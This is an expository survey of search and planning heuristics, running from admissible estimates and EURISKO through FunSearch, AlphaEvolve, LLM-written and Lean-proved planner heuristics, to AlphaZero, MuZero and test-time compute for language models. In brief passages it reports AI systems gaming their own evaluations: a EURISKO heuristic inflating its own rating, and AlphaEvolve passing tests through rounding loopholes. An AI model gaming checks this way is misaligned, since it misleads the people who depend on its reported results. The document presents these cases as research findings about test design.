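Planners that need that guarantee run A* with better admissible estimates. One way to get these is to ignore some of the objects. With the van and only one parcel, the cheapest plan costs 6. Adding the costs for all three parcels gives 18, which is too high because it counts the four drives three times. But if a drive costs only a third as much in each smaller problem, each plan costs 4/3 + 2 = 10/3, and the sum is exactly 10. Such a sum never overestimates, because no action's total cost across the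 smaller problems exceeds its original cost. Scorpion, one of the best current planners, splits costs among many simplified problems in a similar way.

Automatic relaxations can also miss something a person would see at once. In the Spanner planning domain, a worker walks along a one-way corridor, collects spanners on the way and tightens nuts at a gate. Each spanner works only once. In a relaxation that ignores deletions, a used spanner stays usable, so one seems to be enough for any number of nuts. A planner with a heuristic based on this relaxation may send the worker past spanners that he needs and can't go back for. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested six domain-independent heuristics on 90 Spanner tasks in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025). Each solved 30, as many as a search with no guidance.

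### Human knowledge in the 2002 planning competition

The third International Planning Competition, in 2002, had entries of both kinds. Eleven planners worked from the PDDL description alone. Three others, TLPlan, TALplanner and SHOP2, also used control knowledge that their teams had written for each domain. In the delivery problem, such a rule might forbid unloading a parcel anywhere except at its destination. The organisers, Long and Fox (2011), in *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, report these results for the three hand-coded planners and the three automatic ones that solved the most problems:

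| Planner | Type | Solved | Attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP2 | hand-coded | 899 | 904 |
| TLPlan | hand-coded | 894 | 894 |
| TALplanner | hand-coded | 610 | 610 |
| LPG | automatic | 372 | 428 |
| MIPS | automatic | 331 | 508 |
| FF | automatic | 237 | 284 |

The totals are not directly comparable, because the hand-coded planners had 904 problems available and the automatic ones 508. The extra problems were larger, and the organisers considered them too hard for the automatic planners. They underestimated FF, which tried 76 of them and solved 70.

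Long and Fox compared the best planners of each kind on the smaller problems, which both groups attempted. The hand-coded planners were consistently faster in every comparison, though the statistical test did not measure by how much. Their plans were not consistently better. For example, LPG produced better plans than TLPlan on problems where each action had a fixed duration.

Human knowledge helped most on a set of satellite problems that rewarded plans for the amount of data collected. The formal goals were almost trivial, such as leaving each satellite pointing at a certain place. FF met these goals with short plans that collected no data. The two hand-coded planners that tried the problems collected far more data than either automatic planner, because their programmers understood what the satellites were for.

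Long and Fox also wanted to measure the work behind the control rules, but found no useful way to. In about two months, the teams received the problems, studied each domain, and wrote and tested their rules. At least one competitor said the results would have been much worse with less time. The results also don't show how much of the success came from the planners and how much from the rules. For several of the simpler domains, the rules seemed to exclude no more states than FF's heuristic did, and Long and Fox could not explain why the rules still made planning faster.

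### Moving the test into the generator

A planner with no control rules might generate a plan that unloads a parcel halfway and only later detect that this was pointless. With the rule, it never generates such a plan. Newell's work on generality and power suggested this change, which Bennett and Dietterich called test incorporation. A system that could make such changes itself would not need a programmer to write the rules.

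In *The Test Incorporation Theory of Problem Solving*, Dietterich and Bennett consider the problem of finding all pairs of full brothers in a family database. A naive program generates every combination of two people x and y, a mother m and a father f, then tests whether x and y are different males and whether m and f are parents of both. Suppose the database has 1,000 people, half of them male, and nobody has more than two recorded parents or three children. The naive program tests 1,000⁴, or a trillion, combinations.

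Generating only males for x halves that number. Taking m and f from x's recorded parents, instead of the whole database, reduces it to at most 500 × 2 × 2 × 1,000 = 2 million. Considering each pair of parents only once leaves 500,000. Taking y from the children of one of the parents leaves no more than 500 × 3 = 1,500 combinations. The program still has to test whether y is male, differs from x and has the same second parent.

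As with the equation 3x + 4 = 19, the faster program is harder to reuse. It generates only males and their siblings, so a programmer who wanted grandmothers and their granddaughters would have to rewrite it. Knowledge that was in one place in the naive program is spread through the code of the faster one.

The method also can't supply knowledge that is missing from the test. Anyone who knows that people have exactly two biological parents can stop looking after finding two, but the definition of full brothers doesn't include that fact. A system that has only a problem's definition can derive the shortcuts that follow from it, but it needs to learn more about the world to find the others.

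Looking for shortcuts also takes time. Dietterich and Bennett imagined a second program that would improve the first by trying changes and keeping the most efficient result. If this takes more time than it saves, a third program could select which improvements to attempt, a fourth could supervise the third, and so on. They accepted that nobody could build this infinite series, but proposed it as a way to understand real systems, which include only the first few levels or have a programmer do the work in advance.

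### Searching for a program that solves a whole family of problems

One way to automate some of this work is to search for a program instead of a plan. *Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search* (Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and Jonsson, 2021) uses a general search algorithm to look for one short program that solves several problems of the same kind. The program may contain loops and pointers to positions in a list. For reversing a list, the search found a program that sets a pointer to each end, swaps the two elements, moves both pointers inwards, and repeats the last two steps until the pointers meet. This program works for lists of any length and does no searching. The search also found a program that sorts lists.

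The number of candidate programs grows exponentially with the number of lines allowed but does not depend on the length of the lists. To reduce the computation needed to test candidates, Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-up Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search with Landmarks*, start with a single example problem. When a candidate solves it, they test that candidate on the other problems and add the first one it fails on to the test set.

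One program found in this way makes an agent walk to the right end of a corridor, pick up a key, walk back and open a lock. It works for any length of corridor, but only if neighbouring cells have consecutive numbers. This was true in all the examples, so the search did not reject programs for relying on it.

### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the late 1970s and early 1980s, was an early attempt at a program that would invent its own heuristics. It stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so some heuristics could modify others and create new ones. Lenat had it design fleets for a science-fiction war game by simulating thousands of battles. He won the American championship with its designs in 1981, and again the next year after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat examined the results after each night's run and removed the bad ideas, and he estimated that about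 60 per cent of the credit for the first victory was his.

EURISKO also rated its own heuristics, and one of them got a high rating simply by adding its name to the list of those that had helped to discover valuable concepts. The simulated battles were a better test because the score depended on the rules of the game, which no heuristic could alter.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

EURISKO could only make the kinds of changes that Lenat had provided for. A large language model, a neural network trained on a huge amount of text, can propose changes to almost any program, because its training data include a lot of code. Many of its proposals are bad, so the method depends on testing them automatically.

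FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, first made this approach widely known. People write a program that is complete except for one short function, such as a rule for choosing between options. The system gives the language model some of the best versions so far and prompts it to write a better one. It runs the new version, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score. Separate populations of programs develop in parallel so that one early success doesn't dominate. A run typically produced about a million programs.

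One of FunSearch's tasks was online bin packing, in which items of various sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. A standard rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. On one set of test problems with 5,000 items each, best fit used 3.98 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule used 0.68 per cent more. The new rule uses a nearly full bin only if the item fits very tightly, and otherwise uses one that will still have useful space left. In an eight-dimensional grid with three values per coordinate, FunSearch also found 512 points with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496.

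Such rules may work only on problems like the ones used to develop them. Kevin Sim, Quentin Renau and Emma Hart (2025) tested bin-packing heuristics from FunSearch and similar systems on a much wider range of problems. Most of the heuristics did not generalise well compared with simple existing rules, and the researchers doubted that gains on a narrow set of problems always justified the computation needed to find them. This fits the no-free-lunch results, since a rule that exploits one distribution of item sizes will not necessarily suit another.

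AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works much like FunSearch but can change whole programs of hundreds of lines. It uses stronger language models and needs thousands of proposals where FunSearch needed around a million, though testing a single program may take many hours of computing. Google reported that one result, a rule for assigning jobs to machines, recovers on average 0.7 per cent of its worldwide computing resources compared with the rule its engineers had written. AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules in a simulator using records of past workloads. Google also reported that another result sped up an important operation in training Gemini, its language model, by 23 per cent. At Google's scale, saving even a small share of computing can make up for the large amount used in the search.

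The quality of the test limits what such a system can achieve. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in 2025. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved some, but it also exploited weaknesses in the tests. If a test allowed for rounding errors, for example, the system might find a solution that passed only because of that allowance. The researchers had to work hard to write tests without such loopholes.

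### Heuristics for planners

In planning, a bad heuristic can waste time but can't produce an invalid plan, because the search algorithm still checks every action. Corrêa and colleagues took advantage of this by asking a language model to write heuristics in Python. For each domain, they gave the model a PDDL description, two example tasks, and heuristics for two other domains. They repeated the request 25 times, ran all the resulting heuristics on up to 99 training tasks, and kept the one that solved the most. Unlike FunSearch, their procedure never showed the model its earlier attempts.

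They tested the selected heuristics on larger tasks from the 2023 planning competition. In Blocksworld, where the planner must rearrange stacks of blocks, training tasks had at most 29 blocks and test tasks had up to 488. The table compares the heuristics written by DeepSeek R1, a language model from early 2025, with two automatic ones. The first comparison uses the same slow Python planner, and the second uses a highly optimised C++ planner.

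| Domain (90 tasks each) | FF, Python | DeepSeek R1, Python | Additive, C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 66 | 44 |
| Childsnack | 17 | 22 | 29 |
| Floortile | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Miconic | 74 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 28 | 32 | 33 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 30 | 33 |
| Spanner | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Transport | 29 | 59 | 51 |
| Total | 243 | 373 | 324 |

The model's heuristics solved 49 more tasks than the best automatic heuristic in C++, even though they ran in a slower planner. But nearly all of the advantage came from Blocksworld and Spanner, and the C++ planner solved more tasks in four of the eight domains. In Spanner, the model's heuristic assigns a separate spanner to each loose nut and adds a large penalty if there are too few spanners, which delete relaxation doesn't account for. In Floortile, the model's heuristic did much worse than both alternatives. A smaller model trained to imitate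 DeepSeek R1 produced heuristics that solved only 214 tasks, fewer than FF in the same planner.

DeepSeek R1's heuristics cost about $0.77 per domain, and all the experiments together cost about $7. The control rules of the 2002 competition took skilled people weeks to write, although those rules also had to handle time and numerical quantities. Corrêa and colleagues took some of their inspiration from *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025), which uses heuristics written by language models for problems with numbers and for some that are difficult to write in PDDL. It reports results that often match those of the best numerical planners.

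Each of these heuristics is specialised to a single domain. Gestrin and Seipp instead asked language models for a better heuristic for planning problems in general. Their system resembles FunSearch. It starts with either FF or a heuristic that gives no guidance, then makes 320 attempts to improve it. If a new program doesn't compile, a model gets the error message and up to four chances to fix the program. The system runs working programs on 100 tasks from ten domains and keeps a varied collection, from fast and crude heuristics to slow and accurate ones.

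The best program solved 368 of 720 tasks from eight other domains, compared with 352 for the strongest of 19 existing heuristics. Each run cost between $16 and $33, and all 18 together cost about $440. The gain of 16 tasks is small. Some of it may be due to chance, because Gestrin and Seipp picked this program by its results on the test tasks, though they picked the strongest existing heuristic the same way.

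The winning program came from a run that started without guidance, but it is a version of FF with extra penalties, for instance when several actions in the relaxed plan change the same thing. Gestrin and Seipp concluded that the models had memorised FF. Other programs used ideas that Gestrin and Seipp had not seen before. One of these had the highest training score but solved only 306 of the test tasks, fewer than many of the existing heuristics.

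### Heuristics with proofs

None of these language-model heuristics guarantees an optimal plan. Testing can't prove that a heuristic is admissible, because a proof must show that the heuristic never overestimates in any state of any task, including tasks much larger than the training examples.

In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a proof along with each heuristic. Both are written in Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a small program, can check proofs mechanically. The proof has to show that the estimate is zero when the goal holds, and that no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. Together, these conditions ensure that the estimate at the start of a plan can't exceed the plan's total cost.

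The heuristic for the Miconic domain, in which a lift carries passengers between floors, is short enough to check by hand:

h = 2W + R + F.

In the estimate 2W + R + F, W is the number of passengers still waiting, R is the number in the lift, and F is the number of different floors, other than the present one, where the lift has to pick up a waiting passenger or deliver anyone. Each waiting passenger has to get in and out, which takes two actions, and each passenger in the lift has to get out, which takes one. The lift can go directly to any floor, but each trip reaches only one, so it needs at least F trips. If the lift is on floor 1 and two people on floor 3 want to go to floor 5, the estimate is 4 + 0 + 2 = 6, which is the number of actions needed. If one person wants to go from 3 to 5 and the other from 5 to 3, the estimate is still 6, but the lift has to make three trips, so seven actions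 are needed.

The model could run its heuristics on training tasks, read Lean's error messages and revise its work until it found no further improvement. On average it tried about ten versions per domain, which took 70 minutes and cost $17.30. An automatic controller then rebuilt everything and rejected proofs with gaps or new assumptions. It also required the heuristic to solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion and to examine fewer states on the tasks that both solved. Without this requirement the model could have submitted a heuristic that always returns zero, which is admissible but gives the search no guidance.

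The model produced an accepted heuristic for all thirteen domains in the study. With a limit of five minutes per task, these heuristics solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion. The Spanner domain accounted for 42 of the 60 additional tasks. Scorpion did better in four of the ten competition domains, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze. The model's heuristic for Sokoban measures how far each box has to go but doesn't account for the other boxes in its way.

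The language models' training data may have included the competition domains, so the researchers also tested three new domains that they had not made public. The model's heuristics solved 67 of 270 tasks, and Scorpion solved 51. This is good evidence that the models can do more than reproduce published heuristics, although the researchers ran the procedure only once per domain.

Pereira and colleagues describe another way to guarantee admissibility. A language model chooses how to simplify each task, and established methods compute the estimate from the simplified versions, so the model's choice affects only the estimate's accuracy. This approach needs no new proof, but it limits the heuristics to one family, whereas Lean accepts any program that the model can prove admissible.

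A proof also depends on assumptions that the PDDL description may leave out. In Blocksworld, for example, no block can have two others directly on top of it, but PDDL allows tasks that break this rule. The model has to write these assumptions as checks, and the planner does not use the heuristic on a task that fails them. The checks exposed a mistake in one of the competition's own training tasks, where a tile with a robot on it was also marked as empty. Three test tasks in one of the new domains also failed the checks, because the model had relied on an assumption that held in every training task but not in those three. Scorpion could solve one of the three.

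### When is a new heuristic worth the search?

A system can search for heuristics in this way only if it can test them quickly and automatically. Planning, bin packing and job scheduling meet this condition because a computer can run thousands of candidates and compare the results. The condition is much harder to meet when the outcome takes years to observe or depends on human judgement. A programmer can replace the real outcome with a simulator or a score, but the search will then exploit any difference between the two.

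Like a preprocessed road map, the heuristic also needs enough later use to save more time than the search for it took. If a LeanPlan heuristic saves a minute on each task, for instance, it takes 70 tasks to recover the 70 minutes of development. Corrêa and colleagues make a similar point about the earlier method for numerical problems, which used a language model to generate new heuristics for every task, so its use of the model kept growing with the number of tasks. For a single easy delivery, FF's estimate is the better choice because it is available immediately. But counting only the time saved can undervalue a specialised heuristic that solves tasks the general one can't. Of the 595 competition tasks with more objects than any training task in their domain, LeanPlan solved 53 within the time limit and Scorpion solved 13.

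## How much search can a trained network replace?

A program can also learn a heuristic from its own searches. A search often finds a better move than a quick guess, so if a neural network learns to predict what the search will find, the next search starts from a better guess. This is amortisation again, with training in place of a preprocessed map. Researchers have measured the effect most carefully in board games. Training language models can now replace some search in mathematics and planning in a similar way, but the results there are harder to interpret.

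### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. AlphaZero began with the rules and a network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, were random. For any position, the network produces a list p of probabilities, one for each move, and a number v that predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

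Training repeats three steps:

1. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 simulations, in which the network suggests moves and scores new positions.
2. For each position it records π, the share of the simulations that went to each move, and z, the final result of the game.
3. It adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z, then uses the new network in further games.

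Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1, but the search spends 400 of its 800 simulations on that move because it leads to good positions. The network's training target for that move is then 0.5. After training on many such examples, the network gives similar moves a higher probability, and the next search can explore them more deeply.

The quantity that training tries to minimise is

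(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong result. The second is a sum over all moves a and is smallest when p equals π. The third discourages large weights θ.

AlphaZero scores a position with its network's value estimate, v, instead of the roll-outs that earlier Go programs used. To evaluate a move, it averages the scores of all the positions it has examined after that move. Many of the network's errors cancel in this average, whereas minimax bases its choice on a single leaf position and so tends to pick out positions that the network badly misjudges.

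### Which move to examine next

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the selection rule with its constants. At each position in the tree, the program picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)) × (1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652)).

Here Q(a) is the move's average score so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(a) is the probability the network gave it. N(a) and N count tries of the move and of all moves, as in UCT, the rule in earlier Go programs. The last bracket stays close to 1.25 until N reaches the thousands. Suppose the program has run 100 simulations from a position with three moves:

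| Move | Network's probability | Times tried | Average score | Selection value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.60 | 0.706 |
| B | 0.35 | 29 | 0.55 | 0.696 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.714 |

The program tries C next, although C looks worst. If C's average stays at 0.40, its selection value falls to 0.610 and the program returns to A.

UCT tries every move at least once, but AlphaZero's rule may give no simulations to a move that the network rates as very unlikely. If a fourth move had a probability of 0.001, its bonus after 100 simulations would be only 0.013, and the program would need tens of thousands more simulations before trying it. Most of the saving comes from ignoring such moves, but the program can also miss a strong move that the network rates too low. To reduce this risk during training, Silver and colleagues added random noise to the probabilities at the start of each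 search.

### Fewer positions and better judgement

In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish, the strongest conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero still won 28 games of their 100-game match, played at one minute per move, and drew the other 72. Silver and colleagues also found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did.

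Positions per second is a poor measure of computation, because a large network needs far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish's weighted sum of features. AlphaZero also ran on four of Google's specialised chips (TPUs), while Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads. Critics objected that the fixed minute per move and the small memory for stored positions had handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind responded in 2018 with a 1,000-game match under normal time limits, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

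AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after only four hours of training, but the training took a lot of computation. Over nine hours, it used 5,000 TPUs to generate 44 million games. The same chip time would let AlphaZero play about 675,000 moves at a minute each.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong. This is true of the training method, which used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. But DeepMind trained a separate, specialised network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go.

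In 2017, DeepMind tested how well AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero developed, played with and without search. It measured strength in Elo ratings, on which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about ten games for every one it loses. With search, the program was rated 5,185. The network alone, playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055, close to the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. The network could therefore play professional-level Go without looking ahead, but it would have had almost no chance against the same network with search.

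### What MuZero did without

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to search. MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser and colleagues, learns a substitute for them. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. A second part uses a hidden state and a possible action to predict the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third predicts good moves and the final result from a hidden state. The hidden state doesn't have to describe the board, because training only requires the predictions of rewards, moves and results to be accurate.

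MuZero's learned model replaced the rules of the game in three places inside the search. It predicts what each move leads to, whereas AlphaZero used a simulator. The program no longer receives a list of legal moves for imagined positions, but it soon learns to give illegal ones almost no probability. It also gets no signal that an imagined game has ended. Outside the search, MuZero still receives the legal moves in the actual position and the true result of the game.

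MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set new records for average and median scores on 57 Atari video games, where a program normally has no rules to search with. Extra search helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its search time increased to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In the Atari games, it stopped improving at around 100 simulations, and it played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the network's first suggestion. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate for Atari, so looking further ahead helped less.

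Search was still important during Atari training. On Ms. Pac-Man, a comparable network trained without search, using a standard method that learns the value of each action directly, learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. A program may therefore need search to become good at a task even if it hardly needs search to perform it afterwards.

### A small network in Stockfish

In 2017, alpha-beta programs with neural networks could not compete with those that used faster, handwritten evaluations. This changed in 2020, when Stockfish's developers adopted the efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), which Yu Nasu had designed for shogi.

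The network's first and largest layer takes as input which pieces stand on which squares relative to the king. Most moves change only a few of these inputs, so the program adds and subtracts a few sets of weights and keeps the rest of the earlier calculation. This makes the network fast enough to score millions of positions per second on an ordinary processor. The developers trained the network to predict Stockfish's scores for positions after a moderately deep search, so a single evaluation contains some of what a search would have found.

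The developers reported that Stockfish 12, the first version with the network, typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous version. In February 2024 they removed the last of the handwritten evaluation. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search and has won most major computer championships since 2020, usually ahead of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. In chess, a small network with a very large search has therefore worked at least as well as a large network with a smaller search.

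### Chess without search

Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in 2024 and removed the search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in the positions, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced about 15 billion scores and would have taken a single processor 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the scores. Their largest network had 270 million parameters (weights). It scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

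The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. The researchers suggested that people resign lost positions while programs play on, and that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable. In the researchers' own tournament, the network was about 400 points behind Stockfish, which had 50 milliseconds per move.

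Some of the network's weaknesses show what search contributes. The network receives only the current position, so it can't detect that a move will repeat an earlier position and allow a draw. When several moves all win, their scores are nearly equal, and the network may switch between winning plans without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues reduced this problem by consulting Stockfish when the five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99 per cent. Their system therefore used some search during play, in addition to the 24 years of search in its training data. They later changed their paper's title from *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* to the more accurate *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*.

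Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers reported later in 2024 that a transformer with a better representation of the board matched this playing strength with about a thirtieth of the computation. Also in 2024, John Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model on board games and used it to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, with the model itself predicting the result of each move. Adding search considerably improved the model's play, and it reached grandmaster level in chess while examining far fewer positions than a conventional program.

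### The rate of exchange in Hex

In 2021, Andy Jones measured the trade-off between training and search. He trained many AlphaZero-style programs of different sizes to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, and varied how much they searched. The boards ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. A program trained with ten times as much computation could reach the same playing strength with about one-fifteenth as much during games. This held until the search had shrunk to a single position.

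We can use this rate to calculate when extra training saves computation overall. Let T be the original training computation and S the total computation the program would use in all its games without extra training. Training ten times as much requires an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of S, so it reduces total computation when S exceeds about 9.6T.

Jones's figure can't be applied directly to other problems, because Hex on a small board is simple and its rules never change. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues studied the same trade-off for language models on competition mathematics. On questions that a small model could sometimes answer, extra test-time compute (computation spent answering the question) helped more than using a model 14 times as large. On the hardest questions, the larger model helped more, because running a model for longer does little good if it almost never produces a useful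 idea.

### Three ways to use more computation on an answer

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes a roughly fixed amount of computation, so a model that answers a hard question immediately uses little computation on it. There are three main ways to increase that computation.

One way to add search to a trained network is to sample many separate answers. If each attempt has probability p of being right, at least one of k attempts will be right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5 per cent, 20 attempts give 64 per cent and 100 attempts give over 99. This is Newell and Simon's generate-and-test with a much better generator, and it works best when a program can check the answers. Bradley Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that a model which fixed 15.9 per cent of a set of software bugs in one attempt fixed 56 per cent within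 250 attempts, using automatic tests to identify the successes. Without a checker, people often take the most common answer, which can be wrong even when another sample is right.

Another method is explicit tree search, in which an outside program prompts the model to generate several possible next steps and rate them, then continues from the best. In 2023 Shunyu Yao and colleagues tested this on a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be combined as (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). GPT-4 solved 4 per cent of a set of hard puzzles when it wrote out one line of reasoning, and 74 per cent with tree search.

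The most common approach in current systems is a single long chain of reasoning. The model writes out steps before it answers, and along the way it may check a result, find an error and try another approach. OpenAI's o1 made such "reasoning models" widely known in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained one. It gave a model problems with checkable answers and adjusted the weights to make successful chains more likely. The model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent as its chains grew longer. Sampling 64 answers and taking the most common one raised the score further, to 86.7 per cent.

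DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search and gave it up. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and the company could not train a network to score unfinished reasoning reliably. A long chain of reasoning avoids both difficulties because nothing outside the model has to list the alternatives or score them. But it lacks the guarantees of a search algorithm, since the model can return to an approach that has already failed or overlook an obvious one.

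A test can limit both the length and the number of attempts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives limits of a million tokens per attempt and four attempts per problem for its collection of open mathematical problems with answers a computer can check. Systems can also combine long and repeated attempts in a harness, a program that splits up a problem, checks the work and calls the model many times.

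In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on unpublished research mathematics, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with and without a harness. The model solved 7 of 10 problems for $36 when queried directly, and 9 for $1,888 with a harness called ProofCouncil, about 52 times the cost. In the previous round, the harness had solved 7 problems for $3,200 with an earlier OpenAI model. The new model matched that score without a harness at about a ninetieth of the cost. The comparison is loose because the problems were different, but it suggests that better training replaced a great deal of repeated work.

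### Paying for solutions to Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 of them that were still open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their difficulty and interest. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

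GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. At $300 an attempt, a full run costs roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts Astra solved 5 of the 68, at a total cost of over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per problem solved. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list every success:

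| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra's construction disproves this.

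The cheapest solutions to each of the five problems cost $1,586 in total, less than 1 per cent of the overall spending. Nearly all the money went on attempts that failed, and nobody could have known in advance which would succeed. The lower figures that companies sometimes announce can leave out such failures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding solutions to ten open problems took about $2,000 of tokens. The estimate covers only those ten problems, and he also quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledging that the company had tried other major problems without success.

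The additional attempts do not show clearly whether longer attempts or more attempts helped more, because Epoch AI varied the budget, the setup and the number of attempts together. A pricing error gives slightly better evidence about length. Epoch AI did not yet know Astra's prices and at first priced its usage at about half the true rate, so the attempts that used up their budget actually cost between $545 and $572. Within this larger budget, Astra solved one more problem, number 1, for $405, though Epoch AI did not count that solution. Nearly doubling the length of each attempt therefore raised the number of solutions from two to three.

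Repetition also helped on some problems. Problems 548 and 571 each needed three attempts for one success. If Astra has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail three times in a row about 30 per cent of the time, so it may be able to solve a few of the unsolved problems with more attempts. But Epoch AI completed 172 attempts on 56 of those problems without success, and these results don't show whether a given problem would need ten attempts or a million. Repeated successes on the same problem sometimes differed. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression was that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, as did the four proofs of problem 126.

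A low score on this benchmark can underestimate a model's mathematical ability, because the model must also translate its argument into Lean. An 18-page proof about another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean code, mostly because it relied on an advanced result that nobody had formalised. But progress in 2026 was fast. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database from January in which AI attempts succeeded only one or two per cent of the time, mostly on easier problems. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), someone had solved 17 of the 68 selected problems, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs from OpenAI. The benchmark's budget did not apply to that release, so we cannot tell from it how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from more computation.

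### Language models as planners

Planning problems allow a direct comparison between language models and specialised search programs, because both can read the same PDDL description and a validator can check their plans. The language models' early results were poor. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, gave nine models 93 tasks. The two best, GPT-o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in its thinking mode, each solved 59, while the planner Fast Downward solved all but two. Without the thinking mode, Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 54, and its average time fell from 113 seconds to 29.

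Training a network on planners' solutions had not worked well either. In *A complementary study on PlanGPT*, Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier (2026) examined a small language model trained on about 70,000 generated problems that the planner LPG had solved. They concluded that the model was no better than greedy search. The model also needed a separate network for each domain and could handle only a limited number of objects.

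Newer general models do much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, since updated with models from 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Any valid plan counted, whatever its length. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition for this kind of planning and was the best of the three planners in the study, solved 234. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205.

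The researchers also replaced every meaningful name, such as "drive" or "parcel", with a random string so that the names could not serve as clues. This does not affect a planner, which uses only the logical structure.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 |
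| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini led by 11 tasks, but it was ahead in four domains and behind in four, so a different selection of domains could easily have reversed the result. Someone who knew in advance which of the three planners was best for each domain could have solved 253 tasks.

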